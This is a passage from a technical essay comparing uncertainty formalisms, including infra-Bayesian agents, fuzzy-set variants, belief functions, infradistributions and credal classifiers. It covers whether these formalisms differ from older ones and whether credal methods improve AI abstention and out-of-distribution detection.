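| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |
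| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without knowing how common risky worlds were. A Bayesian agent failed to avoid it, but only because its prior was very wrong. The regrets imply that each pull of a trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of ten units per pull. A greedy Bayesian that has identified the better arm would therefore avoid it whenever it assigns more than about a 4% probability to the world being risky.

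In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 equals 99 pulls of the worse arm at 0.4 each. The agent learned which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided it. The greedy Bayesian's median regret doesn't reflect a few disasters, but even a loss of 960 in every risky world, about the worst the experiment allowed, would add less than 10 to its average regret.

The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no states, meaning that an action doesn't affect later rounds. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so it doesn't demonstrate the √T regret that the theorems guarantee.

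### Too much detail, too much caution

A hypothesis with gaps still has to be true about whatever it covers. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that can describe its own movements with fixed probabilities but the people around it only with sets of probability distributions. The law "people may do anything" is certainly true, but it guarantees the robot almost nothing. "Nobody blocks a doorway for more than a minute" is more useful, but it becomes false if somebody blocks one for longer. Finding laws that are both true and useful might take nearly as much detail as modelling the household, in which case infra-Bayesianism would leave the robot with much the same problem. Matolcsi doubts that research on such guarantees will get much further.

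Appel and Kosoy expect constraints to be much easier to specify and learn than a full model. Several laws can also be true at once, and a learner with low regret gets an average reward at least close to the highest that any true law guarantees. A designer can therefore include both weak and strong laws. In their bounds for finite sets of hypotheses, the forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws, so adding laws requires little extra data, though it may require a lot of computation. This is a good answer for a robot that can safely make mistakes while it learns, but it is less reassuring if the first broken law causes an accident.

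The maximin rule can also be far too cautious. In the experiment with changing chances, the agent would still prefer arm 2 if arm 2's range were 0.4 to 0.41 and arm 1's were 0.39 to 1. Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent weighs its hypotheses by a prior, learns which constraints hold, and assumes the worst only about what those constraints leave open. Kosoy and Pathak's learner, which is optimistic about the law, shows that this kind of agent can explore.

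The reply works only if the designer puts the right questions in the prior. Aryal and colleagues put which arm was better in the prior and whether the world was risky in the set, so the agent could learn the first but always assumed the worst about the second. They object that a Bayesian needs a prior that the stated intervals don't supply, but somebody had to supply the intervals too, and raising the bottom of arm 1's range from 0.3 to 0.45 would have reversed the agent's choice. A set requires less information than a full distribution, which is a real advantage when the designer knows only the bounds. But if the designer of the trap experiment had put a 1% probability on risky worlds instead of leaving the probability unspecified, the same program would have acted like the greedy Bayesian, and the theory doesn't determine which version to build.

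## How can one tell a new formalism from an old one renamed?

An infradistribution attaches a scale factor and a constant to each member of a credal set. Extra numbers like these can make a formalism look like a richer kind of belief without adding anything. Fuzzy set researchers have argued about this problem for decades, because they have so many variants to choose from. *A historical account of types of fuzzy sets and their relationships* (Bustince, Barrenechea and colleagues, 2015) lists 21 types.

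### One structure under five names

In 1983 the Bulgarian mathematician Krassimir Atanassov proposed giving each object two degrees instead of one: μ for how far it belongs to a set and ν for how far it doesn't, with μ + ν at most 1. He called the results intuitionistic fuzzy sets. Interval-valued fuzzy sets, which date from the mid-1970s, instead give each object a range [a, b] for its degree of membership. Klement and Mesiar (2018), in *L-Fuzzy Sets and Isomorphic Lattices*, translate one into the other with the map

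(μ, ν) → [μ, 1 − ν].

Someone described as tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.3 can be redescribed as tall to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7. This translation is a one-to-one correspondence between pairs of degrees and intervals.

The map also preserves order. One pair ranks at least as high as another if its μ is at least as high and its ν is at least as low. One interval ranks at least as high as another if both its ends are at least as high. These conditions are equivalent because the upper end is 1 − ν. "And" also works the same way in both systems. For pairs, it takes the smaller μ and the larger ν, so (0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) give (0.5, 0.4), which translates to [0.5, 0.6]. Translating first gives [0.5, 0.7] and [0.6, 0.6], and taking the smaller lower end and the smaller upper end gives [0.5, 0.6] again.

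A lattice is an ordered set in which any two members have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, which serve here as "and" and "or". Klement and Mesiar show that three other kinds of fuzzy set have the same lattice of truth values as Atanassov's pairs. Vague sets are Atanassov's pairs under another name, and grey sets are the intervals. Pythagorean fuzzy sets require μ² + ν² to be at most 1, which allows (0.8, 0.5) even though they add up to 1.3. Squaring both degrees gives (0.64, 0.25), an ordinary Atanassov pair. Squaring never changes which of two degrees is larger, so every theorem about order, "and" and "or" carries over.

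Squaring doesn't preserve averages, though. Suppose two judges give one candidate degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 and give another 0.6 and 0.5. The second candidate has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.5. After squaring, the first has the higher average, 0.41 against 0.305. A method that averages degrees can therefore rank candidates differently with Pythagorean sets than with Atanassov's. But averaging the square roots of the degrees in Atanassov's pairs gives the Pythagorean ranking, so the difference comes from how the degrees are averaged and doesn't require a new kind of set.

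### The dispute over the name

In *Terminological difficulties in fuzzy set theory* (2005), Dubois, Gottwald and colleagues accepted that Atanassov's sets are isomorphic to interval-valued ones, but objected to the word "intuitionistic". In intuitionistic logic, not-not-A is weaker than A, but Atanassov's negation swaps μ and ν, so applying it twice gives back the original pair. Cattaneo and Ciucci, in *A Terminological Debate on Atanassov IFS*, add that this negation breaks the law, which intuitionists accept, that "A and not-A" is always false. For example, if A has the pair (0.3, 0.3), so does "A and not-A".

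The critics seem right about the name "intuitionistic fuzzy sets". Atanassov had chosen it because his sets don't obey the law of excluded middle, but neither do ordinary fuzzy sets. He defended it the same year in *Answer to D. Dubois, S. Gottwald, P. Hajek, J. Kacprzyk*, where he contrasted his approach with that of Gaisi Takeuti and Satoko Titani, who had used the same name for fuzzy sets based on actual intuitionistic logic.

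Dubois, Gottwald and colleagues say that an interval describes a degree of membership that someone doesn't know exactly, whereas a pair comes from separate judgments of membership and non-membership. Bustince and colleagues call the two kinds of set mathematically identical but conceptually completely different. They cite a study in which experts were asked whether they would invest in certain companies. Suppose half would invest in one of them, 30% would not, and the rest give no answer. The pair (0.5, 0.3) describes this directly, and Bustince and colleagues see little sense in the corresponding interval, [0.5, 0.7].

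But the interval is meaningful here, because if the undecided experts had to choose, the share in favour would be between 0.5 and 0.7. The study found that pairs predicted investors' decisions better than ordinary fuzzy sets, which have one degree. That is a reason to use two numbers, but it doesn't favour pairs over intervals.

### Three numbers instead of two

Not every variant reduces to another. A picture fuzzy set describes something like a vote, with degrees for those in favour, those who are neutral and those against, and the remainder for people who stay away. A three-valued set gives each object three degrees in ascending order. Klement and Mesiar consider the map

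(for, neutral, against) → (for, for + neutral, 1 − against),

which pairs up the two kinds of triple perfectly. But the usual order for picture sets compares "for" and "against" first, and looks at "neutral" only to break ties. It ranks (0.2, 0.5, 0) below (0.3, 0, 0). The map turns these into (0.2, 0.7, 1) and (0.3, 0.3, 1), and neither of those ranks above the other, because each is higher in one place.

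No other map works either. In three-valued sets, "and" and "or" are the minimum and maximum in each place, so if you know c, "a and c" and "a or c", you can work out a. Picture sets don't allow this. The triples (0.2, 0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) are different, but combining either with (0.4, 0, 0.4) gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for "and" and (0.4, 0, 0.2) for "or". A translation that preserved these operations would have to send both triples to the same three-valued set.

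The mathematician Florentin Smarandache invented neutrosophic sets, which have degrees of truth T, indeterminacy I and falsehood F. Each can range from 0 to 1, so their sum can be as high as 3. Smarandache (2019), in *Neutrosophic Set is a Generalization of Intuitionistic Fuzzy Set*, claims that they include all the types above as special cases. Atanassov's sets, for example, would be the case in which the three degrees add up to 1, with I equal to 1 − μ − ν.

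Smarandache's own example casts doubt on the claim that Atanassov's sets are the special case of neutrosophic sets in which the degrees add up to 1. The triples (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) both add up to 1. Atanassov's rule for "and" combines them into (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), where the 0.2 is what remains after subtracting the other two from 1. The neutrosophic rule instead takes the larger indeterminacy (the middle number) and gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.5). Smarandache offers this as proof that neutrosophic sets treat indeterminacy better. But if the claim were true, the two rules should agree here, and the neutrosophic result should add up to 1, not 1.4.

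If I is always 0.5, the neutrosophic rules for "and", "or" and "not" leave it at 0.5 and treat T and F just as Atanassov treats μ and ν. So Smarandache is right that neutrosophic sets include Atanassov's, but only if the third number carries no information.

In *On the Neutrosophic, Pythagorean and Some Other Novel Fuzzy Sets Theories*, Sevastjanov, Dymova and Kaczmarek (2021) argue that the three degrees are not independent. They imagine asking 100 people whether Admiral Nelson was a gentleman. If 20 say yes, 30 say no and 50 can't decide, the degrees are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If everyone says yes, nobody is left to say no or be undecided, so (1, 1, 1) is impossible.

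This is convincing for a poll in which each person gives one answer, but less so for conflicting evidence, where one reliable-looking document may support a claim and another contradict it. Still, recording that conflict takes only two numbers that can add up to more than 1. As Klement and Mesiar point out, expert systems such as MYCIN already kept separate measures of belief and disbelief.

### Four requirements and two faulty reductions

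Atanassov, Vassilev and Atanassova (2025), in *Intuitionistic fuzzy sets and some of their so-called extensions*, set out four requirements for a genuine extension:

- Correctness: its definition is precise and consistent.
- Conservativity: it agrees with the old concept wherever the old one applies.
- Fruitfulness: it brings new results or applications.
- Naturalness: it follows from a clear principle and fits the existing theory.

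These are sensible requirements, though people will disagree about the last. Atanassov and colleagues use them to dismiss many rivals, sometimes easily. "Variable fuzzy sets", for example, require μ + ν to equal 1, which makes them ordinary fuzzy sets. But two of their reductions don't work.

One way to turn a neutrosophic triple into an Atanassov pair is to divide each degree by the sum of all three. This sends both (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the original triple can't be recovered. Smarandache raises a similar objection about (1, 1, 1), which is meant to represent a paradox that is fully true and fully false.

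Another version divides each degree by the sum of the highest T, the highest I and the highest F in the whole set. That keeps the two triples distinct if they belong to the same set, but it also alters triples that need no change. In Smarandache's example, a set contains (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The highest degrees add up to 1.1, so the first triple becomes (0.18, 0.09, 0.27), although it already added up to less than 1.

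The other reduction concerns bipolar sets, which record support for a property and support for its opposite. Write p for the first and q for the second, each from 0 to 1. (The original definition uses negative numbers for q.) Atanassov and colleagues claim that

F(p, q) = (p/(1 + q), q/(1 + p))

is a bijection onto Atanassov's pairs, meaning that it reaches every pair exactly once. They do prove that different inputs give different pairs. But to show that F reaches every pair, they prove only that its results never add up to more than 1, which is a different matter.

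The edge where μ + ν = 1 shows the gap. The results of F add up to 1 only if

p² + q² − pq = 1.

If p is at least as large as q, the left side equals p² − q(p − q). This is 1 only when p is 1 and q is 0 or 1. The case where q is larger is similar. F therefore reaches only three points on the edge: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). To reach (0.7, 0.3), for instance, p would have to be about 1.15. The edge matters because the pairs on it are the ordinary fuzzy sets.

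Atanassov and colleagues then use the two results of F as the lower and upper ends of an interval. With full support and no opposition, the lower end would be 1 and the upper end 0.

Even a correct bijection would prove very little. Any two numbers between 0 and 1 can be merged into one by alternating their decimal digits, so that 0.27 and 0.53 become 0.2573. With some care over decimals that end in repeating nines, this is a bijection. It shouldn't count as a reduction, because the merged numbers have no sensible order and no usable rule for "and". If it did count, every two-number theory of uncertainty would be a theory of single numbers, and the dispute about Cox's negation premise would disappear.

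No bijection between bipolar pairs and Atanassov's pairs can preserve the operations. Suppose more support and less opposition is better. Then the "and" of (1, 1) and (0, 0) is the worst possible pair, (0, 1), and their "or" is the best, (1, 0), although neither of the two is itself the best or the worst. This can't happen with Atanassov's pairs. If "or" gives (1, 0), one of the two pairs must have μ = 1, so its ν is 0 and it is already the best pair. Bipolar pairs are therefore a different structure, though this doesn't show that anyone needs them.

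### Six questions

A general test has to consider more than the list of possible values. Cuzzolin describes a theory of uncertainty as having two parts, an object that represents the agent's state and an operation for reasoning with it. A useful comparison asks:

1. Does some translation into the old theory preserve order and operations?
2. Does the translation still hold after the agent learns something?
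3. Does the agent ever decide differently?
4. Is anything shorter to write down or cheaper to compute?
5. Can anyone elicit the extra numbers or check them?
6. Does the new theory include the old one as a special case?

The answers depend on which older theory one compares. For five of the theories in the debate, the closest relatives give these results:

| | Belief functions | Second-order probability | Desirable gambles | Infra-distributions | Neutrosophic triples |
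|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with** | credal sets | one distribution over more outcomes | lower expected values | credal sets over whole histories | Atanassov's pairs |
| **1. Translation** | yes, for the bounds | yes | no | yes | no |
| **2. After learning** | not under Dempster's rule | yes | no | yes | no rule to compare |
| **3. Decisions** | differ after learning | same with expected utility | differ in ties and after surprises | same if the rival keeps to its plan | no rule to compare |
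| **4. Cost** | sometimes lower | often much lower | sometimes lower | lower | higher |
| **5. Checking** | sometimes | with repeated trials | difficult | by recalculation | doubtful |
| **6. Special case** | ordinary probability | yes | yes | yes | yes, with I fixed at 0.5 |

### Belief functions and second-order probability

Every belief function gives the same bounds as some credal set, so belief functions add nothing to what an agent can express at one moment. But when the agent learns something, Dempster's rule and updating the credal set can give different answers, as they did for the ball that wasn't yellow. Belief functions with Dempster's rule are therefore a separate theory, though it is safe only when the rule's independence condition holds.

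Belief functions can also be shorter to write down than the matching credal sets. With ten outcomes, a belief function needs at most 1,023 masses, one for each non-empty set of outcomes, while the matching credal set can have more than 3.6 million corners. A single probability distribution needs only nine numbers, so the saving matters only to someone who has already decided to use sets. The masses are sometimes easy to check as well. For example, one can estimate the chance that John made up his report about the president's age from how often his earlier reports turned out to be invented.

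A second-order probability is a distribution over probabilities, such as the even spread over a coin's possible biases. Its average alone doesn't determine how the agent will learn, but there is a better translation. The even spread gives any particular sequence of h heads and t tails a probability of

h! × t! / (h + t + 1)!

where h! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h. Two heads in a row have a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin. An agent could store these probabilities, never mention a bias, and make exactly the same forecasts. After one head, for example, both versions give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads.

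Second-order probability is therefore ordinary probability over a larger set of outcomes. It is still well worth using because it simplifies reasoning. Twenty coin tosses have more than a million possible sequences, but an agent that reasons about the coin's bias only needs to count the heads and tails.

Decisions change only if the agent also gives up expected utility. Suppose an agent thinks that the 60 other balls in Ellsberg's urn are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. For each bet, it takes the chance of winning under each possibility, and averages the square roots of these chances. It then values the four bets as follows:

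| Bet | Average chance of winning | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| II: black | 1/3 | 0.41 |
| III: red or yellow | 2/3 | 0.79 |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.82 |

This agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as many people do. Its beliefs are additive at both levels, so its unusual choices come entirely from the square roots. An agent can therefore avoid ambiguous bets without a non-additive calculus.

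### Sets of desirable gambles

The most general theory in the imprecise family describes an agent by the bets it would accept. A gamble is a list of payoffs, positive or negative, with one for each outcome. Cuzzolin gives the conditions for a coherent set of desirable gambles:

- It doesn't contain the gamble that always pays 0.
- It contains every gamble that pays more than 0 whatever happens.
- It contains the sum of any two of its members, and every positive multiple of each member.

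These gambles determine the agent's prices. The lower expected value of a gamble X is the least upper bound of the prices α for which X − α is in the set. It is the upper limit on what the agent would pay for X, but it doesn't determine whether the agent would buy at exactly that limit. Two agents can therefore have the same lower expected values, and the same closed credal set, but different sets of gambles.

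The simplest case is a tie, where two agents both value a ticket on heads at exactly half its prize. One is indifferent to an even-money bet on either side, while the other accepts an even-money bet on heads but not on tails. They would quote the same prices and have the same expected values, but they accept different sets of gambles. The difference hardly matters, because changing the odds by a cent would make them agree.

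A more serious case arises when an agent learns something it thought had probability 0. Suppose two agents are certain that a file is on the local disk, and give probability 0 to the cloud and to a memory stick. Both accept any gamble with a positive payoff if the file is on the disk. When a gamble pays nothing in that case, the first agent gives the cloud payoff twice the weight of the stick payoff, and the second gives the stick payoff twice the weight of the cloud payoff. They are offered a gamble that pays nothing if the file is on the disk, wins $1 if it is in the cloud and loses $1 if it is on the stick. Both give it an expected value of 0, but only the first accepts it.

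Now both agents learn that the file isn't on the disk. Ordinary conditioning would divide 0 by 0, but each agent can still update its set of gambles by keeping those that pay 0 on "disk" and using them for the other two outcomes. The first agent now gives the cloud a probability of 2/3, and the second gives it 1/3.

This gain in expressive power is real but narrow. An agent that gave "not on the disk" a chance of one in a million, and split that chance two to one, would behave almost identically and could use ordinary conditioning. A program could also keep a second distribution for use when the first gives no answer. The extra information is also hard to elicit, because an agent has little reason to think carefully about a bet if it is certain the bet will be called off.

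Listing gambles can take less space than listing the corners of a credal set. Suppose an agent knows only that each of 20 outcomes has a probability of at most 0.1. Twenty gambles express this, whereas the credal set has 184,756 corners. But 20 inequalities also describe the credal set, so most of the saving comes from not listing corners.

### Infradistributions

After an update, an infradistribution can't be replaced by a credal set over the outcomes that remain. In the example of the coin and the fight, suppose an agent that planned to bet on heads hears "agree". Once its values are rescaled so that a sure dollar is worth $1, it values a heads ticket at $4 whether the prize is $4 or $8. No credal set gives both values, because doubling the prize would double the ticket's lowest expected value.

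The reason is the constant in each affine measure, which is largest if the boxer had no chance. In that case, heads is impossible after "agree", so raising the prize doesn't help.

But a credal set can do the same work if we let it include the excluded histories. Measure payoffs in units of $4, so that they run from 0 to 1, and let q again be the boxer's chance of winning:

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff |
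|---|---|---|
| heads, after "agree" | q/2 | depends on the choice |
| tails, after "agree" | (1 − q)/2 | depends on the choice |
| the plan won after "disagree" | (1 − q)/2 | 1 |
| the plan lost after "disagree" | q/2 | 0 |

For each q, these are ordinary probabilities that add up to 1. The third row is the constant that the infradistribution adds. An agent that applies the maximin rule to this credal set ranks its options the same way the infra-Bayesian agent does.

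The translation works for any payoffs between 0 and 1. We divide every scale factor λ and constant b by a single number, large enough that λ + b never exceeds 1. We then treat b as the probability of an outcome that always pays 1, and whatever remains as the probability of an outcome that always pays 0. We can ignore measures with negative parts, because the theory's definition requires that the lowest values come from the other measures. Further updates only move more histories into these two outcomes.

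Credal sets over whole histories can therefore express any belief that infradistributions can. The advantage of infradistributions is that the agent has less to keep track of. After ten yes-or-no messages, an agent that keeps the original credal set has to remember what its plan would have earned under each of the 1,023 other sequences it might have received. An infra-Bayesian agent instead keeps one constant for each member of its set.

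This convenience makes the result harder to interpret. Two agents with the same evidence but different plans end up with different constants, so an infradistribution partly reflects the agent's plan. A user who wants to know how likely heads is would learn little from the agent's willingness to pay $4 for a heads ticket. A programmer can still check the constants by recalculating them from the plan and the original set.

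### Neutrosophic triples

Neutrosophic triples are harder to judge because their basic rules cover only "and", "or" and "not". They don't specify how an agent should respond to new evidence, or what it should pay for a bet on a claim with the value (0.6, 0.3, 0.4). Without a rule for updating or betting, no decision depends on the third number.

Under the rules, none of the three degrees affects another either, except that "not" swaps T and F. Klement and Mesiar show that the lattice is isomorphic to the ordinary unit cube, so a triple amounts to three fuzzy degrees side by side. A triple is therefore more than a renamed pair, but calculating its degrees separately doesn't explain how truth, falsehood and indeterminacy are connected.

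Smarandache counts about 2,000 publications on the subject by roughly 1,000 researchers. Better evidence of fruitfulness would be a problem that triples solve and simpler sets don't. Bustince and colleagues looked for such evidence for another elaborate variant, which replaces both of Atanassov's degrees with intervals. They found no application where it outperformed ordinary fuzzy sets or other techniques.

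### When the same structure is worth having twice

Klement and Mesiar accept that two isomorphic structures can both be useful if they have different meanings. They compare the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the n-th root. Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into the arithmetic one, but the two have different uses. If an investment gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next, the arithmetic mean of its growth factors, 1.5 and 0.5, is 1, as if the investor had broken even. The geometric mean is about 0.87 a year, which correctly gives a loss of a quarter over the two years.

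A different interpretation can also get better numbers from experts. Sevastjanov and colleagues found that when they asked experts for Atanassov's two degrees, an expert who chose 0.2 for membership would automatically choose 0.8 for non-membership and consider any other answer a mistake. The same experts had no noticeable trouble giving a belief and a plausibility, which some thought of as a pessimistic and an optimistic assessment. The paper reports this from experience and gives no figures, but it is a practical reason to prefer the belief and plausibility notation.

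Sevastjanov and colleagues present their proposal as an extension of Atanassov's theory within the more general theory of belief functions. Mathematically, it is the same map from pairs to intervals, because when the only outcomes are "belongs" and "doesn't belong", a belief function has just three masses, which are μ, ν and the remainder.

They also require ν to be 1 whenever μ is 0, which seems to be a mistake. If 50 people deny that Nelson was a gentleman and 50 can't decide, μ is 0 and ν is 0.5. The requirement would also rule out complete ignorance, where both are 0, and being able to represent complete ignorance is one of the main reasons to use belief functions.

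Their objection to Pythagorean sets is better. They found no meaning for the square of a degree of membership, and no reason to use squares instead of cubes. An expert who gives 0.9 for membership and 0.5 for non-membership still breaks the Pythagorean limit of 1, since the squares add up to 1.06. Cubes would allow this answer, but the expert would have no better idea of what the numbers meant.

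## Does the choice of calculus change how reliably AI systems behave?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier is a neural network that gives each possible label a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. It does this even for images unlike its training data, so a network trained only on handwritten digits can give a picture of a shoe a 99% probability of being a 7. Researchers want a second signal that shows when such a figure rests on little evidence. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the true probabilities were known.

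### How a classifier learns a set of probabilities

The simplest credal classifier starts from an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. Suppose five networks assign the label "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.55. A standard ensemble reports the average, 0.78. A credal classifier keeps the whole interval from 0.55 to 0.95, does the same for every other label, and treats any distribution that fits all the intervals as possible.

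Other methods change the training. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) changes the training targets to account for the frequent disagreement among people who label data. If 70% of annotators call an image a cat, the usual target gives "cat" a probability of exactly 0.7 and divides the rest according to the other annotators' labels. Wang and Chau require only that "cat" get at least 0.7. Their network has two output layers. The pessimistic one learns from whichever permitted distribution makes its loss largest, and the optimistic one from whichever makes it smallest. The prediction is the set of all mixtures of the two outputs, and the distance between the two outputs measures the uncertainty.

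Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains a random-set classifier, a network that outputs a belief function by giving a degree of belief to sets of labels as well as to single ones. Ten labels form 1,013 sets with two or more members, so the network uses only a small selection, such as 20. The training target is 1 for every set that contains the true label and 0 for the others. The beliefs determine masses, which the equal-split conversion from the transferable belief model turns into probabilities for choosing a label. When Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3, the network's uncertainty stayed low up to 30 degrees either way and rose beyond that. But the test measured uncertainty by how spread out the converted probabilities were, a measure that also works for an ordinary network.

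All these classifiers can abstain by giving each image an uncertainty score and referring the images with the highest scores to a person. Researchers test this by rejecting more and more images and plotting the accuracy on the rest. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. If the scores are useless, the curve is flat.

Another method is conformal prediction, which Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, describe as a layer on top of any standard classifier. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. To get 90% coverage, for example, one can take 99 labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on, note the probability it gave each true label, and find the tenth lowest. If that is 0.3, the layer lists every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A new image's true label will then be on the list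 at least 90% of the time, as long as the image comes from the same source as the 99.

This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are poor, because a poor network just produces longer lists. But it applies only to the average over all images, so coverage could be 99% for clear images and 50% for blurred ones. It also fails when the source of the images changes, which is when an agent most needs a warning. Credal classifiers generally have no such guarantee.

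### The same networks with and without sets

Comparing a credal classifier with an ordinary ensemble can be misleading if one has better networks, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, used the same networks for both. They treated each collection of predictions once as a credal set, using the lowest and highest probability for each label, and once as a distribution that weights every prediction equally. They did this with six kinds of ensemble or Bayesian network, training each ten times.

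The table gives some of their average results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For unfamiliar images they used SVHN, which contains house numbers. The last column gives the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Form of belief | Measure of uncertainty | Average accuracy with abstention | Detecting unfamiliar images |
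|---|---|---|---|
| distribution | distance of the predictions from a central one | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| distribution | mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| credal set | generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 |
| credal set | highest entropy minus lowest | 0.976 | 0.780 |

(Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The Hartley measure converts the set's lower probabilities into masses and gives more weight to masses on larger sets of labels.)

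When each uses its best measure of uncertainty, credal sets and distributions perform equally well at abstention, and sets are slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. But changing the measure while keeping the same form of belief makes a difference of about 0.05, roughly four times the gap between sets and distributions. Credal sets whose size is measured by the difference in entropy, a popular choice, would do worse than a distribution measured by distances.

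The Hartley measure also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets of labels doubles with every extra label. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead using half the largest distance between any two members of the credal set. On 59 datasets with at most ten labels, this measure gave an average accuracy of 86.8% with abstention, compared with 87.1% for the Hartley measure. It took about 0.004 seconds per dataset, while the Hartley measure took nearly nine seconds.

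Their results also raise a doubt about using the size of the set to decide when to abstain. On the same datasets, average accuracy was higher, at 89.2%, when the program rejected cases by aleatoric uncertainty, meaning the chance of error that remains even under the most favourable distribution in the set. A small set can still leave a high chance of error. If a picture could equally well be a cat or a dog and every network gives each label a probability of 0.5, the credal set has almost no width, but any guess will still be wrong half the time.

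### Small gains and missing baselines

Larger comparisons have found similar results. Hofman and colleagues tested many methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For abstention, a single ordinary network was highly competitive, and the methods that beat it included both credal sets and distributions. For images very unlike the training data, a standard ensemble and a credal method were both clearly better than the single network. Hofman and colleagues suggest that how one builds the ensemble matters more for abstention than how one represents its uncertainty.

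Many papers report gains for a new credal method, but the gains are often small. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), for example, tested whether a network trained on handwritten digits could recognise pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. Its credal method scored 0.9963 and the closest rival 0.9940. The task was already almost solved, and the rival belongs to a family of "evidential" methods that came near the bottom in Hofman and colleagues' tests. The credal method's stated probabilities were also less trustworthy, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.3 percentage points against 0.3.

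Wang and Chau's two-headed network sometimes does much better than a five-member ensemble. When both learned from another network's predictions on a dataset with 100 labels, its average accuracy with abstention was 90.6%, compared with 86.5% for the ensemble. But its accuracy without abstention was also higher, at 77.2% against 72.7%, so most of the gain may come from better classification rather than better choices about when to abstain. With real disagreements between annotators, the network scored 97.1% and the ensemble 96.9%. With artificially softened labels, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 93.8% against 93.4%. The network's clearer advantage may be that it needs only one pass for each image, while the ensemble needs five.

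The largest improvement comes from changing what the set is based on. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, compare each new image with the training images, using the features that one ordinary network has learned. Each training image gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how similar it is. If all the similar images have the same label and their weights add up to e, the lowest probability in the set for that label is

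0.95^(1/e).

This is 0.9995 when e is 100, 0.60 when e is 0.1, and less than 0.01 when e is 0.01. The set therefore widens when the network's training data included nothing like the image.

In one experiment, classifiers trained on pictures of blood cells were shown other medical images to test how well their uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Guessing would score 0.5. A credal set built from the disagreements of ten networks scored 0.067 for photographs of retinas and 0.025 for breast scans, which means it nearly always assigned more uncertainty to the familiar blood cells. This can happen because ten networks can agree perfectly about an image unlike any they were trained on. The new method scored 0.995 for retinas and 0.983 for breast scans.

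These results are impressive, but they don't show that the credal set is responsible. The number e already measures how much relevant evidence the program has, and a program could raise an alarm when e is low while keeping ordinary probabilities. In these tests of unfamiliar images, Löhr and colleagues compare their method only with other credal ones. The gain over those was modest on ordinary photographs, at 0.931 against 0.918 for images from a collection similar to the training data. One of these methods, from *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), trains each network in the ensemble to concentrate on a different share of the hardest examples. It scored 0.918, the same as taking intervals from ten ordinary networks.

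Löhr and colleagues and Wang and Chau both cite an objection to this test, which is that a network's uncertainty about a label isn't meant to reveal whether an image comes from a new source. For example, a child's drawing of a cat looks nothing like a photograph, but it may still be clearly a cat.

The methods' computing requirements vary greatly. An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much training as one network, whether its user averages the results or keeps the intervals. The credal version of a Bayesian network that Löhr and colleagues tested took more than twenty times as much training as their own method. Their method needs one network and one further pass through the training data, but it has to store features for up to 45,000 images. Compressing these to 1,000 hardly affected how well it detected unfamiliar images.

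### When one mistake costs more than many successes

Löhr and colleagues designed their classifier for decisions in which the worst outcomes matter most. They measure performance by the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Their rule ignores losses below a threshold and chooses the option with the lowest expected excess over it under the worst distribution in the credal set.

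Two kinds of caution are involved here, about ambiguity and about bad outcomes, and only the first requires a set of probabilities. A designer can make an agent with a precise credence as averse to bad outcomes as they like. Suppose the probability of a label is known to be exactly 0.8, so there is no ambiguity. With a logarithmic penalty and a threshold of 0.5, the rule still reports 0.61, because it gives up some accuracy in the likely case to avoid a very large penalty in the unlikely one.

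The two differ in a simulated driving task. A car can take a long detour or a short road through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. The short road ends in a crash about 27% of the time, but its expected reward is 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour. The agent plans from records of earlier drives, which may include only a few passes through each hazardous cell.

When the records contained no crash, an agent that applied the cautious rule to the observed crash rate put the risk at zero and still took the short road. The credal agent put the risk in each hazardous cell at anything up to 85% after one safe pass and up to 21% after eight. It always took the detour and never crashed. With plenty of data, the cautious rule alone kept both agents off the short road.

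The experiment didn't include a Bayesian agent that treats an unseen crash as possible, and one of the infra-Bayesian experiments had the same weakness. If this agent starts with every crash rate equally likely, it puts the risk in a cell at 1/3 after one safe pass and at 1/22 after twenty. Even after twenty, the risk for the whole short road is 13%, so the worst tenth of the agent's imagined drives would all be crashes. Under the same cautious rule, it would therefore take the detour too. The experiment is a good argument against using raw frequencies from a few cases, but not against using probability.

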